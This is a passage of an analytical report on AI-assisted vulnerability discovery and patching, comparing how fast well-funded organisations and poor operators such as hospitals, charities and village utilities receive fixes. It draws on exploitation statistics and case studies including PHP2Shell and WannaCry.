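Firefox is open source, so public code alone does not explain why volunteers' projects are slower. Mozilla pays engineers to maintain the browser, sets its own release dates, and does not have to wait for outsiders to report flaws. Many open-source maintainers have none of these advantages. Curl shows that a small project can still move quickly when it judges a flaw to be serious. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the project would bring a release forward by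 a few weeks to fix one significant flaw, along with 21 lesser ones.

Businesses that scan their own code also report quick results. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a code-scanning tool, its corporate customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day, compared with about three a day in the open-source programme. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Anthropic does not say how serious the vulnerabilities were, how many customers took part or how many flaws they left unpatched. Anthropic's explanation is still plausible: a company can change its own code without persuading a volunteer to accept the change.

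Much of that code may run only inside the company that wrote it. If a bank repairs its own payment system, the bank and its customers become safer but a village water system does not benefit, so the gap widens. Poor organisations can benefit from fixes to products such as Firefox or Windows, because they run them too. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a system of more than 100 AI agents that helped its researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows networking and login code, four of them critical. Every Windows customer with a supported version can install the fixes at no extra charge.

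### Automatic patch writing

AI models can write fixes as well as find flaws. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in August 2025, teams entered systems that searched programs and repaired them without human help. Using models considerably weaker than today's, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11.

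By October 2025, Google DeepMind's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, and a person had reviewed each one before submission. OpenAI's Aardvark looks for flaws, tries to trigger them and proposes patches. TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* dates the tool to late 2025. In OpenAI's own tests, Aardvark detected 92% of known and planted flaws, but that rate doesn't measure how many of its patches maintainers would accept.

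An AI system found twelve flaws in OpenSSL, three of which dated from 1998–2000 and had survived decades of expert review. The maintainers put the system's own patches for five of the flaws into the official release, according to the developers' account that Schneier quotes in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. People presumably wrote or reworked the other seven fixes by hand.

Even with a good automatic patch, the maintainer has to confirm that the flaw exists, that the patch removes it, and that the change will not break other programs that depend on the code. Suppose a volunteer has six hours a week and each flaw takes one hour to confirm, three to fix, and two to test and release. The volunteer can then deal with one flaw a week. If AI writes the patch and the volunteer needs only half an hour to read it, that rises to nearly two, but this increase is far smaller than the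 increase in reports. AI could also do some of the testing, but deciding whether to accept the change is harder to hand over, because the maintainer has to support it afterwards.

Funding maintainers may help more than running another scan. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Divided evenly among the 680 projects that have received reports, the fund would give each about $51,000, perhaps enough to pay a part-time engineer for a year in some countries.

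Commercial companies can also fix flaws themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reports that the IBM subsidiary Red Hat has fixed 400 flaws and opened its Lightwell clearinghouse to all its customers. Everybody benefits if the fixes go back to the original projects, but if customers get them first, a bank that can afford the subscription can patch before a charity that downloads the same program free.

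### Flaws in embedded devices

The least promising results for poor operators come from the software inside controllers, medical devices and network equipment. In November 2026 the security company Forescout published a study of ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let devices communicate over a network. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch*, reports that Forescout confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them new, and rated 52% of the new ones high or critical.

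Forescout tested what generally available models could do on a small budget. Its researchers first used records of earlier investigations to write 32 rules for recognising suspicious code, such as code that copies more data than its memory can hold. Conventional scanners applied the rules, and AI agents based on Claude models then examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit each suspect piece of code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, with researchers stepping in where necessary. The system began with 362 findings, or 312 after the researchers removed duplicates, and just under a third of those 312 proved real.

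The models cost about $1,200 to $2,300 in total, or roughly $12 to $23 for each confirmed flaw. Automated analysis took about ten hours and validation another 80. Forescout estimated that the same work would have taken nine months without AI (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because the 90 hours exclude building the system, and Forescout knew where to look, having studied seven of the ten stacks in 2020 and 2021. But an attacker could also learn from those published studies, and once someone has built the system, running it again costs little. In the earlier example, an exploit that cost $20,000 became profitable against the last few slow patchers when its cost fell to $2,000. Forescout's figures cover finding and demonstrating flaws, and a working attack on a particular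 device would cost more.

A fix for a TCP/IP stack has to go through each device maker before it reaches an operator. Siemens has identified affected controllers in three of its building-automation ranges, and other manufacturers are still investigating. A hospital might use such controllers for heating and ventilation, and a small utility might have an affected device in a pumping station, without either of them knowing which stack the device uses.

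Some of the devices no longer have a manufacturer to repair them, so Forescout's discovery helps their operators only if it leads someone to disconnect the devices, shield them behind other equipment or replace them. The bank can afford any of these, but the village water system may first have to find out whether it owns one of the devices. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from the announcement where to look. Keeping the flaws secret would be little safer if anyone with $2,300 and some expertise can find them.

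### From a supplier's fix to a poor operator

Anthropic warns on its dashboard that operators may not have widely installed a patch released "upstream", meaning by the original supplier. The amount of work left for a poor operator depends on the kind of software.

| Kind of software | Example | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Cloudflare found 400 serious bugs in its own systems | Nothing, once the supplier has patched |
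| Web browser | Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox | Leave automatic updates on and restart the browser |
| Operating system | Microsoft found 16 flaws in Windows | Install the monthly update, and test it if other programs might break |
| Library inside a product | wolfSSL's maintainers fixed a flaw that let attackers forge security certificates | Wait for the product's maker, then install its update |
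| Building or pump controller | Siemens identified affected controllers | Wait for the maker, then arrange downtime and often a contractor |
| Discontinued device | Some devices in Forescout's study | Disconnect, shield or replace it |

With a hosted service or a browser, a charity with no technical staff can be as safe as the bank. One Firefox update installs 271 fixes, so the hospital that manages 80 installations a year can handle fixes for many more discoveries if they are bundled this way.

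When a library is built into a product, the manufacturer's delay in shipping a fix adds to the operator's delay in installing it. Suppose attackers start using a flaw five days after the library's maintainers fix it, the device maker takes 60 days to ship its update, and the bank and the hospital then take their usual 15 and 90 days to install it. The bank is exposed for 70 days and the hospital for 145. If the device maker had shipped the update immediately, they would have been exposed for 10 and 85 days. The manufacturer's delay adds 60 days to both, which lowers the ratio between them from 8.5 to about 2 but leaves the difference at 75 days. Faster manufacturers would make the hospital much safer, but the difference would shrink only if the hospital installed updates sooner or used equipment that updates itself.

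The backlog of unfixed open-source flaws has a similar effect. Neither the bank nor the hospital can patch these flaws yet. When maintainers clear the 4,458 reports, the bank will install the fixes within weeks, while any that the hospital has to install by hand will join its queue. After researchers found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argued that fixes are only the beginning and asked policymakers for sustained investment in shared software. The hospital would benefit more if some of that money went to helping operators install the fixes.

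## Records of which flaws attackers exploit and how soon

Even when a fix takes months to be released or installed, the flaw does harm only if attackers exploit it. So far they have exploited only slightly more flaws than before, although far more are becoming public. But more of the attacks now start within a month of publication, when the bank has often installed the fix and the hospital still hasn't. The records of victims are too incomplete to show whether small organisations are suffering more as a result.

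### Exploited flaws in the first half of 2026

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared between January and June. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs grew by 45%. Newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of new CVEs, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The share peaked at 2.7% in late 2023.

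These percentages imply about 35,000 new CVEs in the half-year, about 11,000 more than in the previous half-year. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by only about 45, or about one for every 240 additional CVEs.

Many flaws published in spring 2026 could still be exploited, since in 2025 attackers first used 62% of the newly exploited flaws more than a month after publication. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) makes the same point. It also reports that about 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 reached VulnCheck's KEV list within 31 days, a count that depends less on later events. That is much the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

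VulnCheck's total, however, counts exploited flaws rather than attacks, so it would not change if attackers hit twice as many victims with the same flaws. In 2025, a single flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of business programs, let one ransomware gang into more than 100 organisations, many of them in education.

### Why the record looks both calm and faster

The median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to VulnCheck's KEV list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, although early exploitation held steady. The table shows how both can be true, with the 2025 figures halved to make them comparable with the half-year figures for 2026.

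| First evidence of exploitation | 2025, average half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days after | 114 | 156 |
| 1 to 2 years after | 46 | 56 |
| More than 2 years after | 114 | 92 |
| Total | 442 | 495 |

The median fell from 120 days to 80 because fewer very old flaws joined the list. Without flaws more than two years old, it would have been slightly under 31 days in 2025 and slightly over 31 in 2026. The drop is therefore poor evidence that attackers are exploiting new flaws sooner.

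The second row of the table matters more for the gap. Attacks that began in the month after publication nearly doubled, while those that began on or before the day of publication fell slightly. Fast patching cannot stop an attack that has already happened, but it prevents many that start in the following weeks.

A rough estimate of the effect assumes that every fix comes out on the day of publication, that attacks are spread evenly within each row, and that the bank and the hospital run the same mix of software. It counts only days of exposure after the fix. Between the two columns, the bank's exposure falls by about 3%, because fewer attacks start by the day of publication and those expose it for the full 15 days until it patches. The exposure of the hospital, which patches on day 90, rises by about 11%. The difference between their exposures grows by about 14%, and the ratio of the hospital's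 to the bank's rises from 7.3 to 8.4.

That widening is modest and may not last. Early exploitation seems to have been heavier in the first half of 2025 than in the second, so a comparison with the first half alone would probably show a smaller increase or none. Better detection could also explain some of the new cases.

### Why other companies report much shorter times

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that the mean time to exploit has fallen to −7 days, which means the first attack comes, on average, a week before the patch (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The mean for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

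The mean time from patch to exploitation can be negative even if attackers usually strike after the patch. Suppose they exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean is −7 days, but the median is 10. Kutscher concludes that exploitation "routinely" comes before the patch. In VulnCheck's 2025 record, 29% of flaws were exploited on or before the day they were published, which is common but well short of a majority. Kutscher also discusses the mean alongside spy groups that use zero-days against network equipment. Neither a bank nor an organization below the cyber poverty line has a patch for those.

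Rapid7, which sells vulnerability management, measures the time until CISA adds a flaw to its own KEV list. In Rapid7's *Speed is no longer the advantage* (2026), the median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5.

| Source and period | Flaws counted | Clock runs from | Clock runs to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Exploited flaws | Patch | First exploitation | Mean −7 days |
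| Rapid7, 2025 | Apparently serious flaws published that year | Publication | CISA's KEV list | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 |
| VulnCheck, 2025 | Newly exploited flaws of any age | Publication | First evidence of exploitation | Median 120 days |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Newly exploited flaws of any age | Publication | First evidence of exploitation | Median 80 days |

Most of the difference between 5 days and 120 comes from the age of the flaws. If Rapid7 counts only flaws published in the same year, none can have taken more than 12 months to be exploited. Removing flaws more than a year old from VulnCheck's 2025 record lowers its median from 120 days to less than 31. The five-day time to exploit in the earlier examples is therefore realistic for a serious new flaw that attackers exploit, but not for exploited flaws in general.

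### Did exploitation rise or fall?

Rapid7 has given three different accounts of how the number of newly exploited serious flaws changed in the second quarter of 2026. Its *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* (2026) states that the number rose 8% to 40, and elsewhere that it fell 21%, from 45 to 40. Its *New Report* (2026) states that the number held "roughly steady".

The 8% is probably the change from the previous quarter, which would have had 37. The 21% is a mistake, since a drop from 45 to 40 is 11%. A change of five in numbers this small could easily be chance, so "roughly steady" is the best description. Disclosures of serious flaws doubled over the same year, from 4,268 to 8,539.

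Rapid7 also emphasizes flaws that attackers can exploit over the internet without a login or any action by a user. Their share of exploited flaws rose from 53% to 62%, but their number rose only from 24 to 25. The share rose mainly because there were fewer exploited flaws of other kinds.

Rapid7 counted 71 exploited serious flaws in 2024 and 146 in 2025. The 2025 total works out to about 37 a quarter, and the 2026 figures are close to that. By this measure, exploitation doubled before the current surge in AI bug-finding and has stayed level during it.

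Totals also depend heavily on which list is used. For April to June 2026, Rapid7 counted 40 flaws, while SecPod's *What Attackers Actually Exploited* (2026) counted 75 additions to CISA's KEV list, which can include older and less serious flaws. VulnCheck's list was growing by almost 250 flaws a quarter.

There is less evidence from the second half of the year. Marinho (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*, counted 418 flaws in Microsoft's August release, one of which attackers were already using. Schneier's figure of 620 for that month presumably includes more products. Veracode's *CISO Risk Intel Brief* (2026) counted about 974 in September, two of them under attack, and noted that analysts had not yet seen a matching spike in exploitation.

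Those numbers are reassuring about zero-days, but they cover only the day each update came out. They don't count the flaws that attackers worked out from the patches afterwards, which are the greater danger to the hospital. There have also been some serious cases since June. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, reports that a critical flaw in the core of WordPress, the free website software, has been on the list of known exploited flaws since 21 July. PHP2Shell, the emergency over flaws in PHP, came in October, too late for any of the half-year totals.

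### Flaws that AI found

Garrity combined a list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a wider list from researchers at Berkeley. Of the 1,061 AI-found flaws on the two lists, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Anthropic's findings had led to 126 CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of them.

Garrity compares the 1.3% rate for AI-found flaws with the general rate of 1.4% and sees no sign that AI-found flaws are more dangerous. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the general rate includes flaws from earlier years that attackers have only just started using. Without flaws more than a year old, the general rate falls to about 1.0%. But with only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, so the data are consistent with Garrity's view.

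If AI found enough flaws, attacks would increase even at an ordinary rate of exploitation. At 1.3%, another 10,000 AI-found CVEs would mean 130 more exploited flaws, about a quarter of VulnCheck's half-year total. The rate could fall as the number of CVEs grows, since attackers have limited time and need only a few good flaws. The small rise in exploitation so far suggests that the rate is falling.

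The 14 cases also leave Rescorla's question open, because VulnCheck does not say whether attackers already knew about each flaw or learned of it from the fix.

Attackers also use AI, mostly for well-known techniques. For Verizon's annual breach study, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), Anthropic analysed 793 malicious users it had taken action against between March 2025 and February 2026. Exploiting flaws made up 32% of the break-in techniques they sought help with, and phishing 44%. Fewer than 2.5% of all the techniques were rare. Verizon expects this to matter most to organisations below Nather's line, because mass-producing even simple attacks could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Its evidence covers attackers' attempts to use AI, but not how often they succeeded. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches.

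### Old flaws stay in use

Time to exploit measures only how soon the first attack comes. An operator that takes years to patch, or never patches, also needs to know how long attacks continue.

Verizon examined 991 flaws on CISA's KEV list that showed exploitation activity over 12 months. Nearly half were under persistent attack, with activity on an average of 96% of days. Only a fifth of those under persistent attack dated from 2024 or 2025, so operators had had about two years to patch most of them. This supports the assumption in the earlier calculations that a slow patcher stays exposed until it installs the fix.

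Criminals also use old flaws to break into networks and sell the access. Some of the access on offer came through ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two sets of flaws in Microsoft's email server, and most of those offers appeared two to three years after the flaws were disclosed. Sellers typically charge about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's, so at those prices a buyer can get into a network without knowing how to exploit a flaw.

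For other flaws, attacks become less likely over time. Verizon's model, based on about 1,000 flaws over six years, estimates the chance that attackers will return to a flaw within the next 30 days. That chance roughly halves after 30 days without an attack, and halves again at 90 days and at about nine months. After a year it is no higher than for a flaw that nobody has exploited. A hospital that can install only 80 fixes a year could use these estimates to choose which ones to install, if somebody tells it which flaws attackers have used lately.

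### Victims by size and sector

Of the breaches in Verizon's latest data that weren't caused by staff mistakes or misuse, 31% began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% the year before. Exploited flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in. Some of the increase may come from a change in how Verizon gathers its data. It now collects cases in bulk from large extortion and spying campaigns, so one flaw like Oracle's can add a hundred breaches at once. The data also stop at October 2025, before the current wave of AI discoveries.

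Mandiant's figure is almost the same, at 32% of intrusions, and exploits have been the most common way into its clients' networks for six years in a row. Rapid7's figure is only 7%, and 44% of its cases started with valid accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication. The companies probably see different kinds of victims. If a small hospital resembles Rapid7's customers more than Mandiant's, stronger logins would protect it far more than faster patching.

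Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives the breakdown by sector and size.

| Victims | Began with an exploited flaw | Began with phishing | Began with stolen or abused passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 employees | 26% | 9% | 13% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Education | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Public administration | 40% | 20% | 8% |

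These figures are shares of breaches, so they do not measure how likely an organization is to suffer one. A utility that uses default passwords may suffer many break-ins that need no software flaw, which lowers the share due to flaws without making the utility safer. The similar figures for healthcare and finance therefore do not mean that the hospital and the bank face similar risks. The public administration category also combines village councils with national ministries, which attract far more spies.

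Small organisations made up about 96% of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew, so Verizon describes them as disproportionately affected. But they also made up 94% of all breach victims of known size, and Verizon did not know the size of two-thirds of the victims. Since the vast majority of organisations are small, attackers may well hit large ones at a higher rate.

Small organisations seem to cope worse once an attack starts. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026*, 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. These figures don't separate the effect of patching from that of backups, monitoring or staff on duty at night. The smallest group also starts at 100 employees, well above the size of most charities or village utilities.

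Some poor victims, such as local councils, may be worth attacking. Sophos found that 72% of state and local government bodies paid the ransom, more than in any other sector. In Verizon's data, which cover all sectors and probably count cases differently, 69% of victims refused to pay, and the median payment was about $140,000. A council with old computers and a small security budget may still find the money when it cannot run its services. Cheaper attacks on councils could therefore be profitable, even if WannaCry's makers earned little from their victims.

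Rapid7's second-quarter report lists healthcare at 22% of ransomware victims, but this must be a share of the five sectors shown, not of all victims, because the five percentages add up to 100. The figures come from websites where gangs name organisations to pressure them. Verizon suspects that gangs invent some of these victims, and victims that pay quickly may never be named.

Utilities are even harder to assess because Verizon recorded 597 breaches at them but knew the size of only 64 victims, 57 of them small. Spying was a motive in 71% of the breaches where the motive was known, so a utility's lack of money may offer it little protection. Verizon also found 45,000 to 50,000 out-of-support cellular modems with a management page open to the internet. Utilities use similar devices to connect remote sites, and attackers can use them to relay attacks on other people without the owner necessarily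 noticing.

### Website software

A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list for the half-year were in content management systems, the programs that run websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports 163 flaws in these systems, 68 in network equipment such as firewalls and routers, 44 in operating systems and 40 in server software. Many of the 163 were in plugins, which add features such as a contact form or a donation page to a WordPress site.

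Small organisations rely heavily on WordPress because it is free and needs little expertise. A charity may have paid someone to build its site years ago and now have nobody who knows which plugins it uses. Of the attacks in these records, those on WordPress sites are the most likely to affect organisations below the cyber poverty line.

Some of the growth in exploited flaws comes from changes in record-keeping. Garrity links the rise since 2024 to WordPress security companies that began assigning many more CVEs to plugin flaws. Two of them, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws. Attackers may have been exploiting plugin flaws just as heavily before these companies began recording more of them.

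Hacking a charity's website also does different harm from attacking a hospital's records or a village's pumps. It can expose donors' details or infect visitors' devices, but the site often runs on a hosting company's computers, away from the charity's own files. Plugins are easier to fix than pump controllers because the charity or its host can turn on automatic updates.

Some exploited flaws are more likely to affect richer organisations. Attackers were quickest to exploit flaws in security products, developer tools and programs for managing large numbers of computers, which large companies are more likely to own. Another 28 of the exploited flaws were in AI products, which British charities have been much slower to adopt than large businesses.

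### Attacks that nobody records

A flaw is added to a KEV list only after someone notices an attack and reports it. Noticing an attack takes logs, monitoring and someone to read them, which are scarce below the cyber poverty line. If attackers used a flaw only against village water systems, it might never appear on any list. Verizon collects cases from police forces, insurers and firms that investigate breaches, so it will also miss many victims that have no insurance and cannot afford an investigator.

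The companies that keep these records also sell products. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, so it benefits from the message that most flaws can wait. Rapid7 similarly advises customers to concentrate on the systems attackers can reach. Both messages are consistent with the counts, but an independent body with access to the underlying cases could better estimate how many attacks the lists miss.

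CISA's list is the obvious choice for a small operator because it is free and official, but it is far from complete. VulnCheck runs decoy computers with real vulnerable software, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against these decoys. Only 12 of the 61 had been added to CISA's list. VulnCheck's own longer list is also free, but somebody at the water system has to know it exists and check it against the machines they run.

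## Case reports: emergencies that followed the discovery of serious flaws

In October 2026, after AI-assisted audits, PHP's developers fixed two critical flaws in the language behind most websites. Many small organisations had the fix within a day because their hosting company installed it. Others run old versions of PHP on their own servers and may never get an official fix. Emergencies like this one, known as PHP2Shell, attract attention because they are alarming, so they are a poor guide to how often a discovery causes trouble, but they are more useful for understanding how a fix reaches some operators and misses others.

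### PHP2Shell: two years from suspicion to fix

A developer noticed the first flaw in 2024, before AI did. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the developer was fixing a different problem and saw that PHP could mishandle its own memory. In theory, an attacker could use this to run code on a server without a password, but nobody had a working attack. Every proposed fix risked breaking other programs or creating new problems. The security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on a fix, and stopped and restarted work for months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

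The audits ended the argument by showing that the attack was real. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme and reported a way to take over a server on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported another line of attack on 24 August. Everyone working on security at the Foundation then made fixing the fault their top priority.

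Three teams reported the same fault within two weeks, which in Rescorla's model favours publishing the fix. The teams may have been less independent than they look, since Calif was working under OpenAI's programme and all three were examining PHP in the same summer. Still, the flaw probably would not have stayed private for long.

The fix came out 71 days after the first reports, within the old 90-day norm. Anthropic's new 30-day limit would have run out on 10 September and Project Zero's coming 60-day limit on 10 October, so a finder who kept strictly to either would have published the flaw with no patch available. A shorter deadline might have forced an earlier decision, but the team was also short of people. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. Since July, the team had also dealt with more than 100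 reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

### The leak

The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October. Word got out two days before.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records the earliest known attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers start circulating online |
| 21 October, 10:13 | The security company CrowdSec releases a rule that blocks the attack |
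| 21 October, 10:37 | The rule blocks its first attempt |
| 21 October, 13:34 | The CVE entries become public |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes, a day early |
| 23 October | Another PHP flaw becomes public, with no fix |
| 19 November | PHP fixes seven critical flaws, one of them left over from the first repair |

Two companies that knew about the flaws in advance made the leak worse. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, had received the patch early so that its customers could update as soon as it was released. It published the fixed packages hours before the release, which let attackers study the repair while everyone else waited for the patch.

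Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified releasing the fix early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up. Amazon later disclosed the attempt of 17 October, but one attempt is weak justification for giving some customers the fix while leaving everyone else at risk for a few more hours. Those hours mattered most to operators ready to patch at once and made almost no difference to a water system that patches after 105 days.

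The attempt of 17 October came three days before the leak. Either an attacker had found the flaw independently, in which case the audits probably spared slow patchers a longer period of secret attacks, or information about it had already leaked from one of the firms that had the patch, in which case the audits created the danger. The case doesn't show what would have happened without AI, because the developers already suspected the flaw in 2024 and might have either repaired it or left it alone for years.

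### Who could buy time

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October until they could patch them. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to theirs. CrowdSec's customers could filter out suspicious requests almost four hours before the fix existed. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a PHP developer who warned that only an update would solve the problem, so filtering could at best reduce the risk until then.

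InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had installed. A 40-person charity could switch off its website as easily as the BBC could, and with much less to lose, but only if somebody there heard the news that Wednesday, understood that it applied to them, and knew the server password.

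Reclaim Hosting, which serves many schools and universities, spared its customers most of that work by patching its shared and managed sites within a day of the release. Jadin (2026) explains in *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* that the remaining work depended on how much old PHP each service still ran.

| Type of hosting | What Reclaim did | What the customer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Installed the fix | Nothing |
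| Managed | Installed the fix and upgraded sites that ran unsupported PHP | Check that an upgraded site still worked |
| School platform | Moved about 34 schools to a newer system | Learn the new control panel |
| Servers that customers run themselves | Offered fixed versions from 22 October | Reinstall PHP by 27 October, or Reclaim would do it |

A charity on shared hosting, with no technical staff, had the fix two weeks before a bank that patches its own servers on day 15. This reversed the gap between them, as automatic updates did in the earlier calculation. Customers who controlled their own servers had the most to do, although Reclaim set a deadline and stepped in for those who missed it.

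This is one company's account of its own work, and a cheaper host might have done much less. Reclaim had also kept old versions of PHP available because some customers' sites needed them, but it now removes each version when official support ends. That makes the next emergency easier to handle, but a charity with a ten-year-old site may have to pay for a new one or go without.

### How many servers have no fix

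PHP's developers released fixes only for version 8.2 and later. Estimates of how many servers run older versions vary widely. Greig cites a count by the scanning service VirusTotal that found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, with at least 758,000 (15%) showing an unsupported version. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Cran (2026) estimated in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619* that about three in four servers run version 8.1 or older.

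Much of the disagreement comes from servers that hide their version number. VirusTotal's 15% is a share of all the addresses, including those that hide the number, so the true share is probably higher. Cran's figure covers only servers that reveal their version. Careful administrators often hide it, so the servers in Cran's count are probably older than average.

An old version number does not prove that a server is vulnerable, either. Some suppliers adapt fixes to versions that PHP's developers have abandoned, and Reclaim used such a patch for some schools. The counts also do not show who owns the servers. One address may belong to a village council or to a hosting company with a thousand customers. All three estimates date from around the release, so they cannot show how many owners patched in the following weeks.

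PHP also runs inside equipment that few owners think of as a web server. Sanabria, a security analyst, cites a 12-year-old home router, network storage boxes and the control pages of office appliances, and considers them low-risk as long as strangers cannot reach them from the internet. A small clinic may well own such a device, but it is less likely to know whether the control page is reachable from outside.

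Even operators who patched on the first day had to patch again. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another flaw became public two days after the PHP2Shell fixes. The next security release came on 19 November, 27 days later, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) adds that it also completed the original repair. Customers on shared hosting could again leave the work to their host, but a part-time administrator who had given up a weekend to the first round had to give up another for the second.

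### Why mass attacks did not follow

CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 addresses that sent attack requests between 21 and 25 October. New addresses peaked at 612 on the day after the fix, then settled at about 130 a day. Arora and colleagues' decoys recorded much the same pattern.

Few of these attempts could have worked. CrowdSec found that half the addresses sent a single request, whereas the known techniques need several. It attributes this to the lack of a public attack tool that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP server. As of 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported confirmed successes only on decoys. One researcher recorded 35 on a server he had set up to be easy to attack. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government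 agency.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the episode was a real emergency or mass hysteria. If rapid patching had prevented a disaster, attackers should still have broken into many of the servers that had no fix. They had not done so by late October, so the difficulty of the attack probably protected people more than the response did. The response wasn't foolish, though, because nobody could have known on 21 October how soon a reliable attack tool would appear.

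Slow patchers also remain at risk for longer. The security firm Trail of Bits has built, but not released, an attack that its chief executive says works on standard servers. If criminals managed the same on 1 December, the bank would be safe because it patched in early November. The hospital that patches on day 90 would be vulnerable until 19 January, and an organisation on an abandoned version would be vulnerable until it replaced its server. So far, slow patchers have depended on the attack being difficult and on the firms capable of it not releasing it.

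### WannaCry and Equifax: attacks two months after the fix

The WannaCry worm of 2017 shows what can happen when that protection fails. Microsoft released the fix on 14 March. A month later, hackers published an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and on 12 May, 59 days after the fix came out, criminals launched a worm that used it. The bank would have patched six weeks earlier, while the hospital would still have been a month away from patching.

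The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, found that the worm disrupted at least a third of National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Its technology agency had told trusts to install the patch in March and April, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so a patch was available but nobody had installed it.

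More than 40 of the disrupted trusts had no infection. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, much as the BBC limited access to its website in 2026. A news site can restrict access for an afternoon without endangering anyone, but gaining time this way does far more harm at a hospital, which may lose test results and referrals when it disconnects its systems.

These figures don't compare rich trusts with poor ones, and money alone would not have guaranteed that a trust installed the patch. In the same week, attackers began taking the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax through a flaw whose fix was also about two months old. Equifax's own policy was to install critical patches within 48 hours.

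### The cost of hurrying

The PHP2Shell emergency of autumn 2026 was followed by another in November. Java4Shell was a group of flaws, found with an AI model, in software that hospitals, banks and airlines use. An operator still replacing old versions of PHP then had a second urgent job.

Hurried patching can itself cause failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) describes outages between 11 and 17 November at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. A network fault also caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

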